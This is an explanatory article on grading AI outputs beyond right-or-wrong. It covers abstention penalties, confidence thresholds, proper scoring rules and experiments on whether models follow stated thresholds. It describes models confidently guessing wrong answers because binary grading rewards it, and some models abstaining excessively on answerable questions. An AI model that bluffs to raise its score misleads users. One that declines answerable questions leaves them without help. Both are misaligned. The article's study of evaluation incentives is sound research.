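# Graded alternatives to correct-or-incorrect evaluation of AI outputs

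## What binary grading records and what it leaves out

Developers and outside testers measure AI language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. Most benchmarks mark each output right or wrong. Graded evaluation is any scheme that gives an output one of more than two marks, or a number on a scale. Some schemes sort outputs into ordered tiers, such as "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect". Others score the probability that a model attaches to its answer, the harm an error could do, or the evidence behind a claim. Much of the interest in these schemes comes from the complaint that right-or-wrong marking gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a confident falsehood.

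### How a benchmark turns replies into a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems with a short free reply, and the metric is exact match, which counts a reply if it equals the reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. The grader that compares them may be a person, a few lines of code or a second language model (an LLM judge). The grader marks each reply, and the average of the marks is the model's score.

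In binary grading every mark is 1 or 0, and the average is accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define it exactly. Take a question $c$, the set $R_c$ of plausible replies to it, and the subset $A_c$ of replies that abstain, meaning that they decline to answer. A grader $g_c$ is binary if it gives each reply in $R_c$ either 1 or 0, gives 1 to at least one of them, and gives 0 to every reply in $A_c$. For $n$ questions with replies $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

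$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(r_i).$$

The condition on $A_c$ gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this condition, abstaining never maximises a model's expected mark.

An example of the definition in practice comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The question is how many million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, to one decimal place, a short ton (2,000 pounds) of coal coke gives off when it burns. The reference answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues list four possible replies and sort them under four labels.

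| Reply | Label from Jackson and colleagues | Distance from 24.8 | Binary mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | correct | 0 | 1 |
| "25" | partially correct | 0.2 (0.8%) | 0 |
| "28.0" | incorrect | 3.2 (12.9%) | 0 |
| "I'm not certain" | not attempted | none | 0 |

A model that gave this mix of replies to four questions would have an accuracy of 25%. So would a model that gave one correct reply and three as far off as "28.0". Jackson and colleagues calculate accuracy the same way and publish it beside their other measures. They divide the number of fully correct replies by the number of questions, so a partially correct reply adds nothing.

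Binary grading can produce fractional scores when each question is asked several times. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* averages the 0 and 1 marks over all repeats, so a model that solves a problem in three of five attempts scores 0.6 on it. That score is a success rate, not a graded evaluation, because each output was still marked 0 or 1.

The appeal of binary grading is largely practical. Comparing a reply with a stored answer, or running a program's tests, costs almost nothing. The resulting percentage has an obvious meaning, and anyone who holds the reference answers can recompute it. Some teams still choose it deliberately. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, a response is correct only when every field matches the key, there is no partial credit, and no model grades another. The statistics are simple too: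 for $n$ independent questions and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions at 50%. (Few benchmark makers take advantage of this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.)

A binary grade is easy to check only once somebody has decided what counts as a match. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) documents a published scorer for tax questions that deletes decimal points before it extracts a whole number, so "24.8" would become 248. The scorer also rejects every whole number when the correct tax is zero, so no model can earn credit on four of the 96 test cases. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes two rules for replies that a grader cannot parse. One gives them no credit and the other assigns them to the closest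 answer option, and the paper recommends publishing accuracy under both. The choice of matching rule sometimes makes little difference. In AusClinBench, looser matching on the free-text items would have turned only 20 of 458 wrong answers right. Binary grading still involves judgement, as graded scoring does, but the judgement is harder to see because it is in the scoring code.

### Four quantities in one mark

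The three outputs that scored zero in the coal coke table differ in more than one way, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to decide which of at least four things the extra marks should measure.

Degree of correctness is how close a reply comes to the right answer. For a number, this can be plain distance, but closeness also depends on what the number is for. The grading instructions in AA-Omniscience make "25" a partial answer to the coke question, yet they mark "1.5" incorrect where the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library, because an identifier must match exactly. Closeness also depends on the reference. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Approximate Heat Content of Coal and Coal Coke* (2016) gives coke the same figure, 24.800, for 1950, 1955, 1960 and 1965. That looks like a fixed conversion factor rather than a new measurement for each entry, so a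 particular shipment of coke could well be nearer to 25.

Severity is how much harm an error does to someone who relies on it, and it depends as much on how the reply is used as on what it says. The answer "28.0" does no harm in a quiz, but a factory that buys coke for its heat and relies on the same figure will order too little fuel.

A reply's probability of being correct is judged before anyone checks it. Suppose two models both answer "24.8", which is correct, but one was sure with good reason and the other had a 30% chance of being right. Binary grading gives both a 1. A model that says "I'm not certain" is roughly reporting a low probability.

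Strength of support is how well evidence or reasoning backs the reply. It depends, for example, on whether a cited table exists and contains the figure attributed to it.

These four quantities usually rise and fall together, since good evidence tends to make an answer both more likely to be right and closer to the truth, but exceptions are easy to find. This correlation is the best defence of using accuracy as a summary, because one number would rank models well enough if the four always rose and fell together.

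A lucky guess is fully correct even though it was unlikely to be and had no support. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) points out that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with four options per question, uniform guessing scores an expected 0.25 per question while abstaining scores 0. A well-founded claim can also be false. If a normally reliable handbook misprinted the heat content of coke as 28.0, a model that looked it up and cited it properly would have strong support for a wrong answer. Reference answers can contain such mistakes too. Ravikumar cites an audit that found an average error rate of 6.49% across MMLU's questions. When the answer key is wrong, a reply that repeats the mistake scores 1 and a sound reply scores 0.

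A numerically small error can also be serious. If a reply gives the last day for a legal appeal as the 15th when it was the 14th, it is off by only one day, but a client who acts on it may lose the right to appeal. A serious error may not even lower the score. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes a task with budget decisions in which the official scoring checks the reply for expected totals. Controlled replies that omitted or explicitly reversed the decisions still received full credit as long as they included the totals.

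*SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark of the value of search to AI agents, scores whether an answer matches the reference and separately audits whether the source text establishes that reference. The audit of its original 400 questions found 270 references supported, 106 with insufficient evidence, 6 ambiguous and 18 contradicted. So for almost a third of the questions, a reply could match the reference without clear backing from the source. This rate may not hold for other benchmarks, but it shows that the gap between matching a reference and being supported by the source occurs in practice.

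Adding a category for abstention recovers a little of what binary grading leaves out. AusClinBench, although strict, reports correct answers, declined answers and confident errors separately, because a hospital can route a declined answer to a human but not an error that nobody has noticed. The extra category also helps with questions that have no available answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such questions exist whatever a model's size or search ability, so accuracy will never reach 100%. "I don't know" may be the best-supported reply to those questions. Kalai and colleagues concede, however, that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", since the three categories ignore the size of an error and the degree of uncertainty.

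### Names, ranks and equal steps

When there are more than two marks, the kind of scale they form matters. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard terms in 1946. On a nominal scale, the values are only names, as with blood groups. On an ordinal scale, the values have an order, but the gaps between them have no fixed size, as with gold, silver and bronze medals. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius.

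The coke replies can be scored on all three kinds of scale. Distance from 24.8 is an interval measure, but it exists only for replies that contain a number. "Incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct" form an ordinal scale. Adding "not attempted" makes the set of labels nominal, because the label doesn't establish whether "I'm not certain" ranks above "28.0", or above "25". Someone has to decide what an abstention is worth before it can be ranked.

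Averages need equal steps, and tiers do not supply them. Suppose that model A gets half of its questions right and half wrong, while every reply from model B is partially correct. Code the tiers as 0, 1 and 2, and both models average 1. Code them as 0, 1 and 3, and A leads by 1.5 to 1. With 0, 2 and 3, B leads by 2 to 1.5. All three codings respect the order of the tiers, and the replies have not changed. If the codes are $s_0 < s_1 < s_2$, the average is

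$$s_0 + (s_1 - s_0)\,P(\text{at least partially correct}) + (s_2 - s_1)\,P(\text{correct}).$$

The size of each step is therefore a weight set by whoever chooses the codes. One model scores at least as high as another under every coding only if its share of replies at or above each tier is at least as large. A has the larger share of fully correct replies, but B has the larger share of replies that are at least partially correct, so the order of the tiers alone is not enough to rank them.

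Binary grading has an advantage over scales with more grades. Its two marks have only one step between them, so models rank the same whatever numbers the marks are given, as long as "correct" gets the higher one. But binary grading still assumes that every question counts the same, so a model loses one mark whether it misses a drug dose or a heating value.

### How much testing is binary

Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks in 2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect other people's tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests repairs to software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten mainly used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". IFEval, a test of following instructions, fits that description slightly less well than the other eight because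 it combines several pass-or-fail checks into a composite score.

The tenth was WildBench, in which language models mark replies to real user conversations from 1 to 10 against written criteria. Kalai and colleagues list it as giving partial credit for "I don't know". Under the criteria, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 to 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) scores 5 to 6. This wording suggests that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fabricated answer.

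Ten benchmarks chosen for their prominence are a small sample. The review by Bean and colleagues covers 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Scores that allow partial credit against a correct answer appeared in 20.9%, but only 0.9% relied on them alone. These figures don't directly give the share of benchmarks that are binary, because an LLM judge can also return a plain yes or no.

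In late 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to the index's scoring table, five are pass-or-fail and together carry half of the weight. Three others, with 35%, give graded or partial credit. They test office work, business software and changes to code, where an output has many parts that can succeed or fail separately. The ninth, AA-Omniscience, contributes two scores. Accuracy has 10% of the weight, and a measure that improves when a model abstains instead of answering wrongly has 5%.

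The index suggests that partial credit has spread more than credit for admitting ignorance, though one firm's selection cannot establish a trend, and the nine evaluations differ in kind from the ten of 2025. The five pass-or-fail tests include HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. Models are prompted to give a confidence score with each answer, but only the answer counts towards the index.

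## Scoring an answer against "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that binary grading, which never makes abstaining the best choice, helps explain why language models still invent facts after the later stages of training. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. The arithmetic behind the proposal is easy to check, but experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether models act on the stated penalty.

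### Why guessing pays under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing was still the best strategy under binary grading, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being marked correct, while "I don't know" has no chance.

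The general argument is short. A model does not know the answer key, so its beliefs amount to a probability distribution $\rho_c$ over possible graders $g_c$. By definition, each of these graders gives a 1 to at least one reply that is not an abstention. At least one real answer therefore has a positive chance of earning the mark:

$$\max_{r \in R_c \setminus A_c} \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[g_c(r)] \;>\; 0 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[g_c(r')] \quad \text{for every } r' \in A_c.$$

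Under correct-or-incorrect scoring, a model gains by guessing instead of answering "I don't know", however little it knows. This is also true of a model with a search tool when the search finds nothing useful.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. Binary grading scores the guesser higher, 64% to 60%, even though it gave 360 wrong answers.

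Binary scoring also penalizes methods that reduce invented answers. Researchers can catch some of these answers by checking whether a model answers related questions consistently. If this check withheld 200 wrong answers and 20 right ones on a 1,000-question test, accuracy would fall by two percentage points despite the 200 fewer errors. A developer who chose the version with the higher accuracy would discard the check. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the main leaderboards still score answers only as right or wrong.

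The proof concerns the best possible reply, so it does not show how strongly binary benchmarks shape real models. It also does not explain where false answers come from, which Kalai and colleagues address in a separate statistical argument about a model's initial training on text. They expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

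### A penalty that rewards abstaining

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect $p - (1-p)\lambda$ from giving it. This is better than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, $t$. Solving for the penalty gives $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, the rule Kalai and colleagues propose. The table shows the expected score for answering at three values of $p$.

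| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, $p = 0.6$ | Expected score, $p = 0.8$ | Expected score, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile once the probability of being correct exceeded two thirds.

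The idea is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for rejecting cases that a pattern recogniser is likely to get wrong. Some exams have also used penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. These penalties can be quite mild. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but anyone who can rule out one option still does better by answering.

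Other papers put the same rule on different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead counts losses from a perfect score. An abstention loses 1 point and an error loses $1/(1-t)$, so at $t = 0.9$ one error loses as many points as ten abstentions.

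The choice of scale matters when somebody averages results over several thresholds. At $t = 0.9$ an error costs 9 points on the scale of Kalai and colleagues but only 0.9 on that of Terven and colleagues, so the strictest threshold can dominate an average on the first scale. (On the other, an even average over all thresholds amounts to the Brier score, a common score for stated probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on correctness.)

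Terven and colleagues' scale also gives a simple formula for a model's average score:

$$\text{average score} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t),$$

where coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Always abstaining scores 0. A model beats that only if the share of its answers that are correct is greater than $t$.

### The fixed penalty in AA-Omniscience

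AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that supplied the coal coke question, uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. Jackson and colleagues took the general idea from the makers of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, who had suggested deducting something for each error. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions fully correct and $i$ incorrect, then its Omniscience Index is

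$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}.$$

The index can reverse a ranking by accuracy. When the index launched in 2025, GPT-5 on its "high" setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions. That is about 49% of all 6,000 questions, so its index was around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the index, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question ($c = i = 0$) would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the index, although even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. The threshold would then be one third, and a model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0.

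A score of zero seems right for the abstaining program, since it gives its user neither correct nor incorrect answers. The 33 models that failed to beat it gave at least as many incorrect answers as correct ones. Someone who can easily check answers might still prefer one of those models, but for that person an error does less harm than a correct answer does good, so a penalty of 1 is too high.

Partially correct replies also score 0, because they count towards $N$ but not towards $c$ or $i$. For the coke question, "25" scores the same as "I'm not certain", so a model with high confidence in 25 but low confidence in the decimal place gains nothing by offering the rounded figure. This avoids choosing a fraction of credit for "25", but a score of zero would be too low for many buyers of coke.

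Scores have risen steeply since the launch. As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, on its maximum setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. But the change does not explain the rise, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% that it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions that it does not get right. But a model can have a low rate without much knowledge, since the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model.

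Claude Fable 5.2's lead also depends on the penalty. The same replies would score about 43 with a penalty of 3 and about −29 with a penalty of 9. A model might abstain more often if the prompt specified the higher penalty, but the AA-Omniscience prompt specifies only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, not how much better.

### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues argue that it is hard to compare models fairly when the question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that often says "I don't know" does best when the penalty is high, and one that guesses more does best when it is low, so no model can be best under every hidden penalty unless it is always right. If the question states how confident a model should be before answering, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

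They propose an open rubric, a line in the prompt that gives the threshold $t$ and the points for each kind of reply. They would add it to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, because another specialised test would leave the incentives in the main ones unchanged. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being correct exceeds $t$. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without requiring the model to state a probability.

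One objection is that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model might learn to be careful only when it sees the rubric. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm errors cause in actual use. But this harm depends on the question, the application and the user, and they expect that developers would struggle to agree on one hidden penalty. A stated penalty allows objective grading even if someone picks it at random.

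They also allow the line to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first question. This makes the idea more practical than the objection suggests, since a hospital could set a high threshold once for all of its staff. It is still unclear whether a model that learned caution from rubrics would stay cautious in a conversation without one.

In 2026, *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, which includes an experiment on such rules. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the paper's code, four frontier models attempted all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different abstention instructions, and their replies were classified with SimpleQA's own grading prompt. In the *Nature* version, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores $t$ and a wrong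 answer scores 0, which gives the same threshold as before.

Moon reports that all four models abstained more as $t$ rose, but that at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$, where the penalties are 3 and 9, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave at $t = 0.75$ were correct, and fewer than 90% at $t = 0.9$.

On an easy test, a model that got 95% of the answers right could beat the abstaining policy at $t = 0.9$ by answering everything, without judging what it knows. On a hard test, it has to tell its good answers from its bad ones to do that. A negative score shows that a model should have abstained more, but not which part of the decision went wrong.

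### Testing whether models follow a threshold

Moon tried to separate the abilities a model needs to score well by following a stated threshold. The model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A model that abstains more often might be responding only to the permission to abstain.

The main experiment covered 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four openly documented families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The experiment used short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. On 500 of them, Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording at different thresholds, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

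The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | Rule only, $t = 0.5$ | Rule only, $t = 0.75$ | Rule only, $t = 0.9$ | With extra line, $t = 0.5$ | With extra line, $t = 0.75$ | With extra line, $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
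| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At $t = 0.75$, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the checkpoints' abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter rule should raise it. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

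Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but it did not rise without the extra line either, and it rose by less than three points in Phi-4, which had plenty of room. Changing the wording had larger effects. At $t = 0.75$, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that allowed abstaining without mentioning any threshold led to a rate of 55%.

Moon also used a monotonicity test, which checks each question across thresholds. If a model declines a question at $t = 0.5$ because it puts its chance of being correct at 40%, it should also decline that question at 0.75. If it answers at 0.75 instead, no fixed belief about its answer can justify both decisions. With the rule alone and five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, checkpoints failed this test on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with a mean of 13.5%.

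Failures are fairly strong evidence against compliance, though some could come from random variation or from the stated threshold changing what a model believes. A pass is weaker evidence for compliance, because a model that always abstains never fails. With the extra line, no checkpoint failed on more than 7.6% of its questions, largely because the checkpoints declined to answer almost all of them.

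That caution was excessive. At $t = 0.5$, the final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions, but it got 32% of them right when Moon made it answer. Moon also applied a threshold from outside, to the models' recalibrated assessments of their own answers. Across the 12 checkpoints, this threshold let through 46% of answers at $t = 0.5$, and 71% of these were correct, whereas with the extra line the checkpoints answered only 7% of questions.

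To test directly whether the checkpoints compare the probability of being correct with the threshold, Moon gave them the probability. For 50 questions, the prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, the chance that it was correct (from 20% to 95%) and the scoring rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a measure where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They scored 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice without any question or answer. So poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole problem, although two of the model families gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability.

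These models are small, and their results should not be extended to frontier models. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, the final versions from Moon's four families scored lower at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining, as did the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment. Unlike the frontier models, though, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. Among the larger models in Moon's study, Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 when the prompt supplied the probability, but its abstention on real questions barely changed with $t$. For models of any size, a high abstention rate alone is not evidence that the model is following the rule.

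### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model that fails to follow stated thresholds could still abstain for sensible reasons. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between a model's confidence and its decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each of four models gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

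GPT-4o, the model analysed most closely, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, so it behaved roughly as if it had its own threshold, although the prompt only told it to be careful.

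To test whether confidence causes abstention as well as predicting it, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They calculated the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

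This is good evidence that something like confidence affects the decision. But Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so their intervention may have acted partly on the inclination to abstain, as well as on how sure the model was of its answer.

In a last experiment, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half of the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which can't be right on a test where a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. Abstaining also meant asking a better-informed model for advice,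 which may be more attractive than admitting ignorance and getting nothing.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite failure when they varied the penalty for errors. Several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so extreme that frequent abstention would have scored best. The models' stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, but this was appropriate, since a penalty does not make an answer less likely to be correct.

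Differences in prompt wording probably account for part of the disagreement. Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find a better one. These studies suggest that models have useful information about which answers are doubtful, but that how doubtful an answer must be before they abstain depends heavily on how the prompt is phrased.

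### Whether training helps

If the guessing argument is right, a model trained with penalties for errors should guess less than one trained with binary marks. Terven and colleagues tested this in an early phase of their work, using three open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained one version of each model with binary marks and another with points deducted for errors.

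Terven and colleagues then scored both versions on two sets of questions, with penalties for errors. The version trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points on a scale where a correct answer earns $1-t$. This is the most direct support for the claim that binary rewards teach guessing, although a model would be likely to do better on the kind of score it was trained for. In five of the six comparisons, the penalty-trained version still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

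Their main experiment tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. Before training, with the threshold in the prompt, the model answered 79.4% of TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of its answers wrong, for an average score of −0.141. Four variants of reinforcement learning raised the score to between −0.027 and +0.009, and the model answered far fewer questions and made proportionally fewer errors. None of the planned comparisons between variants was conclusive, including the one that tested whether the penalty in training should vary with the stated threshold.

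The training method may be part of the reason. It compares several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the average of the others. If every reply gives an answer, each loses the same $t$, so the threshold cancels out of the comparison. The model therefore learns about this penalty only from questions where it sometimes abstains.

Terven and colleagues got clearer gains by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate copy to judge whether each answer was correct. They withheld answers that the copy rated below the threshold. On TriviaQA, this selector let through 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, and scored +0.042. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, it scored −0.012, slightly worse than abstaining on every question.

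When Moon trained models directly to decide whether to answer or abstain, the learned behaviour did not always carry over to new thresholds. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the final OLMo 3 model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at 0.75, a threshold it had not trained on, than it would have by always abstaining. The weak results for OLMo 3 therefore do not rule out the method.

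But OLMo 3 easily lost the caution it had learned. When Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, the model trained at two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at $t = 0.75$ to answering more than 90%. The model trained at four thresholds answered 93% with the same line added. The training examples had also told the model to answer whenever the prompt contained no scoring rule, and on such prompts it abstained 6.6 percentage points less than before training.

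## Scoring the probability a model states

When a model answers or abstains under a threshold, its choice shows only whether its confidence is above that threshold. If it states a probability with each answer, users can apply their own thresholds, and an evaluator can score the probability. The score must not reward the model for overstating or understating its confidence. Meteorologists developed suitable scores for weather forecasts decades ago, and researchers now use them to test and train language models. So far, stated probabilities have often been better for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct than for estimating that likelihood.

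### Scores that reward an honest number

Let $q$ be the probability that a model states for its answer, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is $(q-c)^2$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Both are losses, so lower is better.

A scoring rule is proper if a model that believes its answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect the best score by stating $p$. The expected Brier score is

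$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is smallest when $q = p$. Any other value of $q$ makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is proper. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero also gives $q = p$.

The absolute distance $|q-c|$ between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $c$ (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) is not a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty is $p + (1-2p)q$. This is linear in $q$, so stating either 0% or 100% minimizes it unless $p$ is exactly one half. For example, when $p = 0.6$, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%.

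The two proper scores differ most in how they treat a confident error:

| Stated probability of a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A single wrong answer stated with 100% confidence makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite, so evaluators who use this score usually cap it. The Brier score, by contrast, hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9%, although 99.9% implies a tenth as many errors. This matters little in a quiz but a lot if software acts on any answer above 99.9% without a human check.

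### A calibrated model can still be uninformative

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

The Brier score measures more than calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts. Group a model's $N$ answers by stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, all with the stated probability $q_k$, of which a share $a_k$ are correct. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

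$$\text{average Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The proof uses the algebra above, which gives an average score of $(q_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$ within each group. Averaging the second term over all groups gives $a(1-a)$ minus the resolution. A high reliability term is bad, despite the name, because it measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual fraction of correct answers. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

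Three hypothetical models give the same 100 answers and differ only in the probabilities they state. The answers are correct for 45 of 50 easy questions and 25 of 50 hard ones, for a total of 70.

| Stated for the easy half | Stated for the hard half | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
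| 100% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

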